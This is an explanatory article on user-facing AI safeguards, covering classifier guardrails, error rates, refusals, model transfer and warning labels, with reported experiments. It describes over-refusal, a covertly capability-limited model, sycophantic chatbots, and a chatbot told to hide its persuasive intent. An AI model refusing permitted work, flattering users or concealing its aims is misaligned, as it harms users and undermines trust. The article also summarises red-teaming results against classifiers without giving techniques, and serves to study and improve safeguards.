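# Interaction-Level Safeguards in AI Products: Guardrails, User Controls, Accessibility, Appeals and Feedback

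## What are interaction-level safeguards?

Interaction-level safeguards are protections that act at the point where a person uses an artificial intelligence (AI) product or is affected by it. Examples include a blocked answer, a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, a setting that turns off its memory, a request for permission before it sends an email, and a form for appealing an account suspension. These safeguards differ from those that developers build into an AI model during training, and from a company's internal governance rules and committees.

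### A medical question and a doctor's appointment

Suppose a woman in the United States gets a blood test showing high potassium. She asks a chatbot whether her blood-pressure tablets could be the cause, then lets an AI agent, a system that takes actions with software tools, book her a doctor's appointment. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a product for questions like these, which more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT each week.

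Some safeguards apply before she types anything. OpenAI limits the health feature to logged-in users aged 18 and over. She chooses whether to connect her medical records and can ask health questions without them. By default, ChatGPT shows a permission prompt each time it would use those records. She can also choose to always allow access, but that single choice at the start can remove the protection of these prompts from every later conversation.

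When she sends her question, it may trigger a guardrail, an automatic check that blocks, changes or redirects what a user asks or what the AI answers. If she had added that her heart was fluttering and she felt faint, a guardrail could have replaced the ordinary answer with advice to call an ambulance. The answer may also come with a warning. OpenAI warns in its announcement that ChatGPT can still make mistakes, and that people should verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

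The booking poses a different risk because the agent now acts outside the conversation. An approval prompt asks the user to allow or deny an action before an agent takes it. Here, it could show her the clinic, the date and the health details that the agent is about to send. OpenAI describes a check that any sharing of health information through another connected app matches the user's request. It also says ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions.

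These safeguards also matter to people who never opened the chatbot. When a patient's AI agent calls a clinic to book an appointment, the receptionist may want to know that the caller is a machine, and the clinic may not accept the booking. Bruce (2026) reported in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, believes health systems must choose between blocking patients' agents and building their own.

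If the agent books the wrong day, she can cancel. Removing her data is slower and less complete. When a user disconnects a source of records, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. Neither step retrieves what the agent has sent to the clinic. She can also report a bad answer to the company. If the company misreads a question about drug doses and suspends her account, she can appeal if it offers appeals. Outside researchers, or users who compare notes, can audit the product by asking it the same question many times and looking for a pattern, such as worse advice for older patients.

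The table sets out the main kinds of safeguard by the moment at which they act.

| When | Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Age check | Verifies or estimates a user's age and restricts features accordingly |
| Before use | Settings | Let the user limit what the product stores, remembers or does |
| Before use | Parental controls | Let a parent limit a teenager's use |
| During use | Guardrail | Blocks, changes or redirects a request or an answer |
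| During use | Label or warning | Informs people that they are dealing with AI, or that its output may be wrong |
| During use | Explanation, source or confidence signal | Gives the user something against which to check an answer |
| During use | Approval prompt | Holds back an agent's action until the user allows or denies it |
| Afterwards | Undo | Reverses an action or restores an earlier version |
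| Afterwards | Feedback or report | Sends the company a rating or complaint about an output |
| Afterwards | Appeal | Gives a person a way to have a decision reconsidered |
| Afterwards | Audit | Looks for faults across many cases |
| Throughout | Accessible design | Lets disabled people use the product and its other safeguards |

### Safeguards in training and company governance

Companies tend to describe their protections as layers. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*, guidance for businesses that build on those models, lists four: the model, the safety system around it, the application, and "positioning" (what the business tells people about the system's abilities and limits). Interaction-level safeguards can belong to any of these except the model. The boundaries between layers are partly a matter of convention. Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*,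 a course unit for developers, also has four layers, but one of them is the instructions a developer writes for the model, and documentation is part of the user experience layer.

Training has the widest reach because it affects every answer. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians on realistic test cases, and in July 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model for free users, had become better at detecting when someone may need urgent care and at prompting users for missing context. If the woman's potassium level is dangerous, a well-trained model can include a warning in its ordinary answer, even if she reads no separate notice. But training ends before she uses the product, so it can't establish whether she agrees to send her test results to a particular clinic. Only she can decide that, and the product has to pause to get her decision.

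Protections outside the model are also quicker to change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, gives an example in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that pointed users with election questions to sources such as TurboVote. A company can add a banner mid-campaign without retraining the model. Anthropic also runs classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as harmful or harmless, during conversations. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply.

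Company governance covers decisions that users cannot make, especially whether and when to release a product. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its evaluators found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before the launch, the company developed new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Governance led to an interaction-level safeguard in this case, but it cannot replace such safeguards, because a release committee does not see individual conversations, such as one in which a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine.

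These protections have no settled place in lists of AI safety measures. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 measures from 13 frameworks into four categories and 23 subcategories. The protections that users encounter are spread across three of the categories. Filters and labels for AI-made content are technical measures, rules on who may use a system are operational ones, and "User Rights & Recourse" is a subcategory of transparency. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), a proposed architecture for governing AI, instead puts them in a tier of "interface and workflow safeguards", separate from protections in algorithms and data. The tier includes ways to override the system, explanations, and contestability, which means that an affected person can challenge an AI decision and have it reconsidered.

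Developers layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that a single failure does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces the usual illustration from the 2026 edition, a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which one slice covers the holes in another.

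The picture assumes that the model and the guardrail fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a trained model gives a dangerous answer to 10 of every 100 dangerous requests, and that a guardrail misses 1 in 10 dangerous answers. If the two failures are unrelated, only 1 request in 100 succeeds. But if the same odd phrasing gets past both the model and the guardrail, as many as 10 in 100 can still succeed, in which case the guardrail adds no protection.

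### Origins in interface design

Many of these safeguards grew out of research on how people use computers. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, condensed 168 pieces of design advice from industry guidance, articles and research papers into 18 guidelines. Much of the advice was already old. Donald Norman in 1994 and Kristina Höök in 2000 had recommended verification steps to prevent unwanted actions by software agents, and eight of the 18 guidelines match principles that co-author Eric Horvitz had published in 1999.

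Several guidelines describe features that are now common in AI products. Guideline 2 is to make clear how well a system can do what it does, and a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a simple version of it. Guideline 9, on efficient correction, covers editing an AI's output before accepting it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons fit guideline 15, on granular feedback, and privacy and memory settings fit guideline 17, on global controls. Microsoft cites guidelines 2 and 9 by number when it recommends warning users about inaccuracy and letting them review and edit output. For guidelines 15 and 17, the resemblance does not establish that the guidelines led companies to add the features.

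Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group published the *People + AI Guidebook* on 8 May 2019, during the conference at which the Microsoft guidelines appeared. The guidebook has six chapters for product managers and designers. One of them, *Feedback + Control*, covers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, ways to opt out, a reset to the non-personalised version, and a manual way to finish the task when the AI fails. It also advises on how to respond to a user who has given feedback. For a running app, a bare thank-you is the weakest option, and "Your next run recommendation won’t include hills" is among the better ones, because the user learns what will change and roughly when.

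Both publications offered design guidance without measuring safety. Amershi and colleagues asked 49 practitioners to find examples of 20 popular products, among them music recommenders, email services and voice assistants, following or breaking each guideline. After the team removed duplicates and misreadings, 313 applications and 277 violations remained. One of the guidelines that products broke most often was to explain why the system did what it did. These results show that designers could recognise the guidelines in real products, but the team did not claim that people who used a compliant product made fewer mistakes or came to less harm, and the results do not show this. The team wrote that high-risk fields such as robot-assisted surgery might need their own guidelines, and that a system could satisfy the guidelines on social norms and bias and still damage someone's livelihood.

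Google PAIR describes its guidebook as "methods, best practices and examples for designing with AI". The recommendations are based partly on dozens of internal user studies. Google keeps the details of these studies private, so outsiders cannot check what they measured.

### Three tests of a safeguard

A control can appear on a screen and still make no difference. In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) distinguish a feature from its affordance, the action it suggests to the user, and from the outcome. A button is a feature, clicking is the action it suggests, and a submitted form may be the outcome. They object that many evaluations examine only the model, although most people use it through an interface that shapes what they do. Their review cites an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in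 which statements about an AI system's motives changed how people understood and used it, even though the model stayed the same.

Their review also includes a safeguard that the people who needed it could not use. Zhang and colleagues studied ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their chat history but withhold it from training. At the time, doing both required a request form that OpenAI had placed inside an FAQ page, and none of the participants managed it. OpenAI now has a model-training control in ChatGPT's settings menu.

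It therefore helps to put three separate questions to any safeguard:

- **The operation test:** does it work as its maker describes? An approval prompt passes if the agent really waits for an answer and obeys a refusal.
- **The behaviour test:** do people act differently because of it? The same prompt passes if users stop mistaken bookings that they would otherwise have let through.
- **The harm test:** do fewer people suffer harm, such as a missed treatment or the exposure of private records?

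A safeguard can pass the operation test and fail the behaviour test. In a hypothetical case, a company places the notice "Check doses with a pharmacist" under every chatbot answer about medicines. Engineers inspect 10,000 of these answers and find the notice under all of them, so it operates as described. Researchers then run a controlled experiment. They randomly assign 2,000 people to two equal groups, one that sees the notice and one that doesn't, so that only the notice or chance can explain a difference between the groups. They preregister the study, publishing their question and method of analysis before collecting data, so they cannot quietly switch to a more flattering result.

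In the group with the notice, 30% of people check the dose, compared with 29% in the group without it. The effect size, which is the difference a safeguard makes, is 1 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +5 percentage points. The method used to calculate this range would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that the notice changes behaviour. The data are compatible with a gain of 3 points, but not with a gain of 20.

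Testing whether the notice reduces harm would take a much larger study. If one user in 1,000 takes a dangerous dose and the notice halves that rate, researchers need about 47,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could enrol that many, but it would also have to find out what happened to them after they closed the app. Behaviour is easier to observe but is an imperfect substitute. A person who checks a dose against an unreliable website is no safer, and a warning that scares someone away from the chatbot may leave them with no advice at all.

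## How do guardrails decide what to block, and what do users see?

Most guardrails give each message a score and compare it with a limit the company chose. A product may run one such check before the model answers and another while it writes. The model's training also affects whether it answers.

### From message to result

Suppose the woman with the high potassium result asks a chatbot, "How much potassium would be fatal?" She is frightened and wants to know how close she is to danger. The same words could come from a poisoner or from someone thinking of suicide, who should get a crisis referral.

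An input classifier checks the user's message before the model replies, and it may check other text too. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

The classifier gives the message a score, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The company sets a threshold, the score at which the product intervenes. The product would block the woman's question at a threshold of 0.5 but let it through at 0.8. A company can choose a threshold based on how many refusals it will tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic set thresholds at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT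 conversations.

Written rules determine what the classifier treats as harmful. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution, uses them to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden messages, and trains the classifier on those examples. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy each time it checks a message, so a company can change a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports F1 scores of 79% to 83% for the model on two sets of test messages. An F1 score combines the share of harmful messages that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

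If the message passes, the model may answer in full, answer in part or refuse, depending on its training. An output classifier then checks the reply in small batches as the model writes it, so a block can cut an answer off partway through. Newer systems check the reply together with the question, because a reply such as "Yes, that would be enough" is harmless if the user asked about paint but harmful if they asked about poison.

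| Result | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Refusal | A message declining the request, with or without a reason |
| Partial answer | General information without the most dangerous details |
| Transfer | An answer from a less capable model |
| Paused or ended chat | No answer until the user edits the message or starts again |
| Account action | A warning, stricter treatment of later requests, or a ban |

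### Why many blocks are mistakes

A false positive is a harmless request or person that a safeguard treats as harmful. Even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones, because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones.

If 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, 1,000,000 messages include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag 950 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones. The product therefore blocks 10,940 messages, of which only about 9% are harmful. The table repeats the calculation for lower false-positive rates.

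| False-positive rate | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |

The table describes progressively better classifiers, since each catches the same 950 harmful messages while wrongly blocking fewer harmless ones. A company that only raises the threshold of its existing classifier also blocks fewer harmless messages, but it misses more harmful ones. Suppose the higher threshold cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and the share of harmful messages caught from 95% to 70%. The product then wrongly blocks 8,991 fewer harmless messages and lets through 250 more harmful ones, which is about 36 fewer wrong blocks for each extra harmful message that gets an answer.

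Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the harm. If the harmful messages ask for insulting jokes, most people would accept the exchange. If they ask for help with a biological weapon, a company may prefer to annoy 36 people, or many more. So one product can reasonably use different thresholds for different subjects.

False positives also add up over time. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages, each with an independent 1% risk of being blocked, has a 63% chance of being blocked at least once. If the risk per message is 0.05%, that chance is about 5%. In practice the risks are not independent, because a toxicologist's messages resemble dangerous ones far more often than a poet's do.

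### Error rates at Anthropic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The prototype described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an updated version did better, cutting the success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

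The successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, works in two stages. First, a check that uses little compute screens every exchange by examining the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. If this check flags an exchange, a more accurate classifier examines it, and the product blocks the exchange only if that classifier also finds it harmful. The first check can therefore be oversensitive without causing refusals. In an earlier version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first check passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

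Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That includes correct flags, so there were at most 500 false positives per million messages. The system added about 1% to computing costs.

Most of those flags may still have been wrong. In the worked example above, where 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them makes 950 correct flags per million messages. A total of only 500 flags per million means that requests for help with weapons are rarer than 1 in 1,000, or that the classifier misses many of them. If 10 messages per million were harmful, at least 490 of the 500 flags (98%) would be mistakes. Users would rarely be blocked, but almost all of those who were would be innocent.

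Anthropic paid people to attack the system, a practice called red-teaming, to measure what gets through. The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one technique produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system.

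The apparently large improvement is based on small counts. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The attackers also faced somewhat different questions and rewards across rounds. The tests are good evidence that the system usually operates as described, but they cannot establish how many attacks it prevents outside the laboratory.

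### Errors by subject and language

An average error rate can hide much higher rates for particular groups. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the technical paper on the first version, reported that the guardrail wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and 26% of those from GPQA, an expert-level test. The guardrail could thus have blocked about a quarter of a professional chemist's questions while hardly affecting a school pupil. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the problem was partly a lack of technical knowledge.

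Language can produce the same kind of inequality. A classifier trained on few examples in Swahili, or in a mixture of Tamil and English, may be worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless messages written that way. A threshold that works in English can then block more of the harmless messages, miss more of the harmful ones, or both.

Suppose people send a million harmless messages, 950,000 in languages with a false-positive rate of 0.05% and 50,000 in a single language with a rate of 1%. The product wrongly blocks 475 messages from the large group and 500 from the small one. Its overall false-positive rate of about 0.1% looks low, but people writing in the single language are wrongly blocked 20 times as often as everyone else.

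Raising the threshold for everyone would help these speakers but would also let through more harmful messages in English. A separate threshold for each language avoids that if the company measures both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed messages in each one. Test questions translated from English are a poor substitute for local material because they leave out the slang and insults that people use. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% is a single average, so readers can't tell from it whether the company's classifier treats speakers of different languages equally.

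### Transfer to a weaker model

When a guardrail refuses a harmless request, the user gets no answer. Anthropic tried an alternative in June 2026 when it launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Opus 4.8 also answered requests flagged as suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model.

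The transfer makes a false positive less harmful. The woman asking about potassium still gets an answer, though not from the best model. The transfer also limits what a malicious user gains, as long as the older model is safe enough. Anthropic's technical documentation reports that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Fable 5's classifiers detected the tasks and transferred them to Opus 4.8.

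Since a mistake disrupted users less, Anthropic could accept more of them. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that fewer than 5% of sessions included a transfer. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, since one session can contain many messages. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the approach a "safety margin". The classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe.

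According to the same announcement, Anthropic widened the margin under outside pressure. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and considered the case borderline. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

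The biology safeguards, by contrast, became less strict. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so a question about a blood test was likely to go to the weaker model. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut biology-related transfers to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

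Users should notice the change most when they ask everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means. The guardrail still covers virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so the effect on safety is harder to judge than the benefit to users.

Anthropic told users about transfers in these areas from the start, but Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had also secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", and it reversed the policy within days of the launch.

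Anthropic argued, in a defence quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. It concluded that choosing an invisible safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff". Secrecy is open to a practical objection as well as a moral one, because a user who doesn't know that a guardrail has weakened an answer may rely on that answer and cannot report the mistake.

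Anthropic says that, under the current design for Fable models, users see a notice when the model has switched and a label with the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The original request may then trigger another transfer, because it is still part of the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the chat, and they can edit the request or send it to the other model themselves. Neither model answers attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

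A wrong block can also cost the user money. Where Anthropic charges by usage, it tries to disrupt coordinated attacks by billing for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including those flagged for biology. It limits these charges to the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but a biologist can still be charged when a legitimate question is blocked.

### Partial answers

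Over-refusal, or declining acceptable requests, can come from the model's own training as well as from classifiers. OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This worked for openly malicious requests but worked badly for dual-use questions, which can serve both legitimate and dangerous purposes.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, which could come from someone preparing a public display or building a bomb. OpenAI's older model o3 supplied the full specifications, but it refused outright when the same request was worded more suspiciously, so the result depended on a guess about intent.

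GPT-5, released in August 2025, used a method OpenAI calls safe completions. The model declined to give the requested specifications, explained why, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain the training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Two scoring models rate each practice answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward is the two scores multiplied together:

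reward = helpfulness × safety

In an invented example that multiplies helpfulness by safety, a complete but dangerous answer scores 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but hardly helpful, so it might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation with safe alternatives might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful answer that stays within the rules. The safety score can also fall between 0 and 1, so a minor breach lowers the total score less than a serious one.

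The team compared the approaches on 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair of answers without knowing which model had written them. The judges rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%; the rest were ties.

These two models differ in much more than their safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in that respect. The smaller models scored 90% on safety with safe completions and 87% with refusal training, which the team treats as a match. Safe completions still led on helpfulness, 53% to 30%. The new method therefore probably explains most of the original gain in helpfulness but only part of the gain in safety. Automatic grading of the smaller pair found that the model trained with safe completions gave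 unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

When GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, they were generally less harmful than o3's. On a set of 620 such prompts, automatic graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages don't measure how often either model gave an unsafe answer.

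OpenAI has kept this aim in later models. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports fewer unnecessary refusals and safer handling of unsafe requests than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rates for either. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same request, and the model may repeatedly refuse someone who was flagged by mistake.

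### How people react to refusals

The way a product refuses a request strongly affects how people feel about it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to judge eight chatbot responses each. Before each response, participants read a question and were told to imagine asking it with either an innocent or a malicious motive. They then saw a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal and rated it on seven-point scales.

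Full answers scored about 5.5 for satisfaction. The table gives the difference in points between each kind of refusal and a full answer.

| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 | −2.98 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
| Refusal with an alternative topic | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
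| Partial help | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

On every measure in the table, partial help lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The imagined motive had almost no effect on the ratings overall. Giving a reason helped transparency ratings most, undoing more than half of the drop from a flat refusal.

However, Zheng and colleagues defined partial help as a deliberately vague or incomplete answer that does not mention that anything is missing, which is different from a safe completion. Participants rated these answers as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, so some of the advantage may have come from people not noticing that the chatbot was withholding something. That would be dangerous for the woman with high potassium, who might mistake a vague answer for a complete one and decide not to call a doctor.

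Openly declining and then suggesting something related scored much worse. But the suggestions could be as thin as "some general resources", and GPT-5's answer about fireworks offered considerably more. Yuan and colleagues' reviewers preferred answers like GPT-5's to refusals, though they were comparing two answers side by side and didn't need the help themselves. Neither experiment tested the most useful comparison, between partial help with a statement of its limits and the same help without one.

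The questions in *Let Them Down Easy!* were also mild, such as how vaccines work, which classic jokes have lasted and how to light a fire without matches, so almost any refusal looks unreasonable. The participants were playing a part, and they rated their feelings immediately afterwards. The study does not show whether a real user would rephrase the request, try another chatbot or give up, or whether any of these responses reduces harm.

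### The same answer for different people

A guardrail that examines only the words of an answer can miss dangers that depend on the reader. For example, a chatbot might recommend a salt substitute to someone who wants to lower their blood pressure. This is reasonable advice for many people, but many salt substitutes contain potassium, which could seriously harm someone whose blood potassium is already high. A classifier that screens for weapons, hate speech or self-harm would not flag the answer.

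Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this problem in *Safe for Whom?*. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and again for particular people whose profiles included details such as income, debt, illness and isolation. Healthcare and finance professionals had written the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability.

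The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") when rated for a generic user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when rated for highly vulnerable users. This drop appeared for all three models and both subjects. For users of medium vulnerability, health answers scored about a point lower than for a generic user, while scores for financial answers hardly changed. For users of low vulnerability, answers scored 5 to 6, so the generic rating was, if anything, too cautious.

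Having users explain their situation would only partly fix this. The researchers added one, three or five personal facts to the questions. Even with five, the average rating for highly vulnerable users rose only from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the generic rating.

The problem does not seem to be which facts people choose to mention. About 100 people per topic ranked the facts they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals ranked those that mattered most for safe advice. For health questions, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average. However, people may mention less in a real conversation than they predict in a survey, and the study did not cover longer conversations in which a chatbot could ask for missing facts.

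The exact scores may be unreliable because the researchers did not check the AI judge against human experts and used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each topic. The judge may also mark an answer down more than a doctor or financial adviser would, because it has just read about the person's debts and illnesses. But however accurate the judge is, an average safety score for a generic user cannot establish that an answer is safe for the person reading it.

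## Do labels, disclaimers and reminders protect users?

When a guardrail lets through an answer that is wrong or unsuitable for its reader, a warning may be the only protection left. It helps only if it changes what the reader believes or does. In two large experiments from 2026, a notice that a chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect on people's beliefs or actions. A notice that a chatbot had instructions to change people's minds cut its influence roughly in half.

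### How a warning could work

Labels on AI products carry at least four different messages, and evidence about one of them does not settle the value of the others.

| Message | Example of wording | What a reader could do |
|---|---|---|
| This is AI | "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Stop assuming that a person is replying |
| This may be wrong | "This answer may contain mistakes" | Check the answer elsewhere |
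| This system tends to flatter you | "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" | Discount its praise or ask someone else |
| This system is trying to persuade you | "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" | Look for flaws in its arguments |

The woman with the high potassium result opened the chatbot herself, so a notice that it is an AI gives her no new information. A notice that the chatbot may be wrong is more useful, but it doesn't identify which sentence to doubt.

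Research on product warnings, which Todkar (2026) summarises in *The Transparency Trap*, treats responding to a warning as a sequence of steps. People have to notice the warning, understand it, judge it relevant to their own decision, and act on it. The losses at each step compound. Suppose 100 people get an answer about medicines with a warning to check the dose. If 80 notice the warning, 90% of those understand it, half of those think it applies to them, and a quarter of those check, only 9 people check the dose.

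A bigger banner that all 100 people notice would raise that number to about 11, if the later rates stay the same. Rewording the same-sized banner so that everyone who understands the warning believes it applies to them would raise the number to 18. Designers can easily make a warning more prominent, but it may be failing at a later step.

### Warnings about flattery

Chatbots often flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, which is called sycophancy. In earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label could prevent this.

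The analysis covered 2,610 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant had been in a real dispute similar to one of four described situations, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. They discussed the dispute in an eight-turn chat with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the participant had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

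The chatbot was the same for everyone. The researchers randomly varied only the banner that stayed above the chat:

- The control group saw no banner.
- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The flattery banner identified the chatbot as AI and warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong.
- The harm banner repeated the flattery warning and added that such behaviour had damaged people's relationships and well-being.

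Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and judged whether they had been in the right. They also rated statements about repairing the conflict, such as "I should apologize for what happened". The table compares each banner with no banner in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Basic banner | Flattery banner | Harm banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
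| Trust in its performance | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05* | −0.08* | −0.09* |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03* | +0.06* | −0.01* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Even the largest of these effects is small. With a difference of 0.18, a random person who saw the banner would report less trust than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

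The two stronger banners therefore made people slightly more sceptical of the chatbot, but did not reliably change how they judged their own behaviour. People also said they were less likely to return to the chatbot. This could reduce harm indirectly if they followed through, but the experiment did not measure whether they did.

The contrast between trust and judgement is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth detecting. The stronger banners could have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by that much, since the confidence intervals extend to −0.19 and −0.20. The estimates of −0.08 and −0.09 are also close to the −0.11 for trust in performance, which was statistically significant. The evidence is firmer that the harm banner did not usefully increase willingness to repair the conflict, because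 that confidence interval extends only to +0.09.

The researchers offer three explanations, none of which they tested. First, a banner may affect people's deliberate opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood, and the banners did not change that feeling. An earlier study found that flattery from humans can influence people who recognise it as insincere. Second, people may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that it is happening to them, so the warning fails at the relevance step. Third, a warning may make people think they understand the system, which could increase their reliance on it.

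They also recommend changing the chatbot's behaviour, for instance by having it present several points of view or ask questions before it takes a side. These changes would protect people who ignore banners.

### Disclosing an intent to persuade

A different warning worked much better. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, introduced itself on behalf of a campaign for the policy. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

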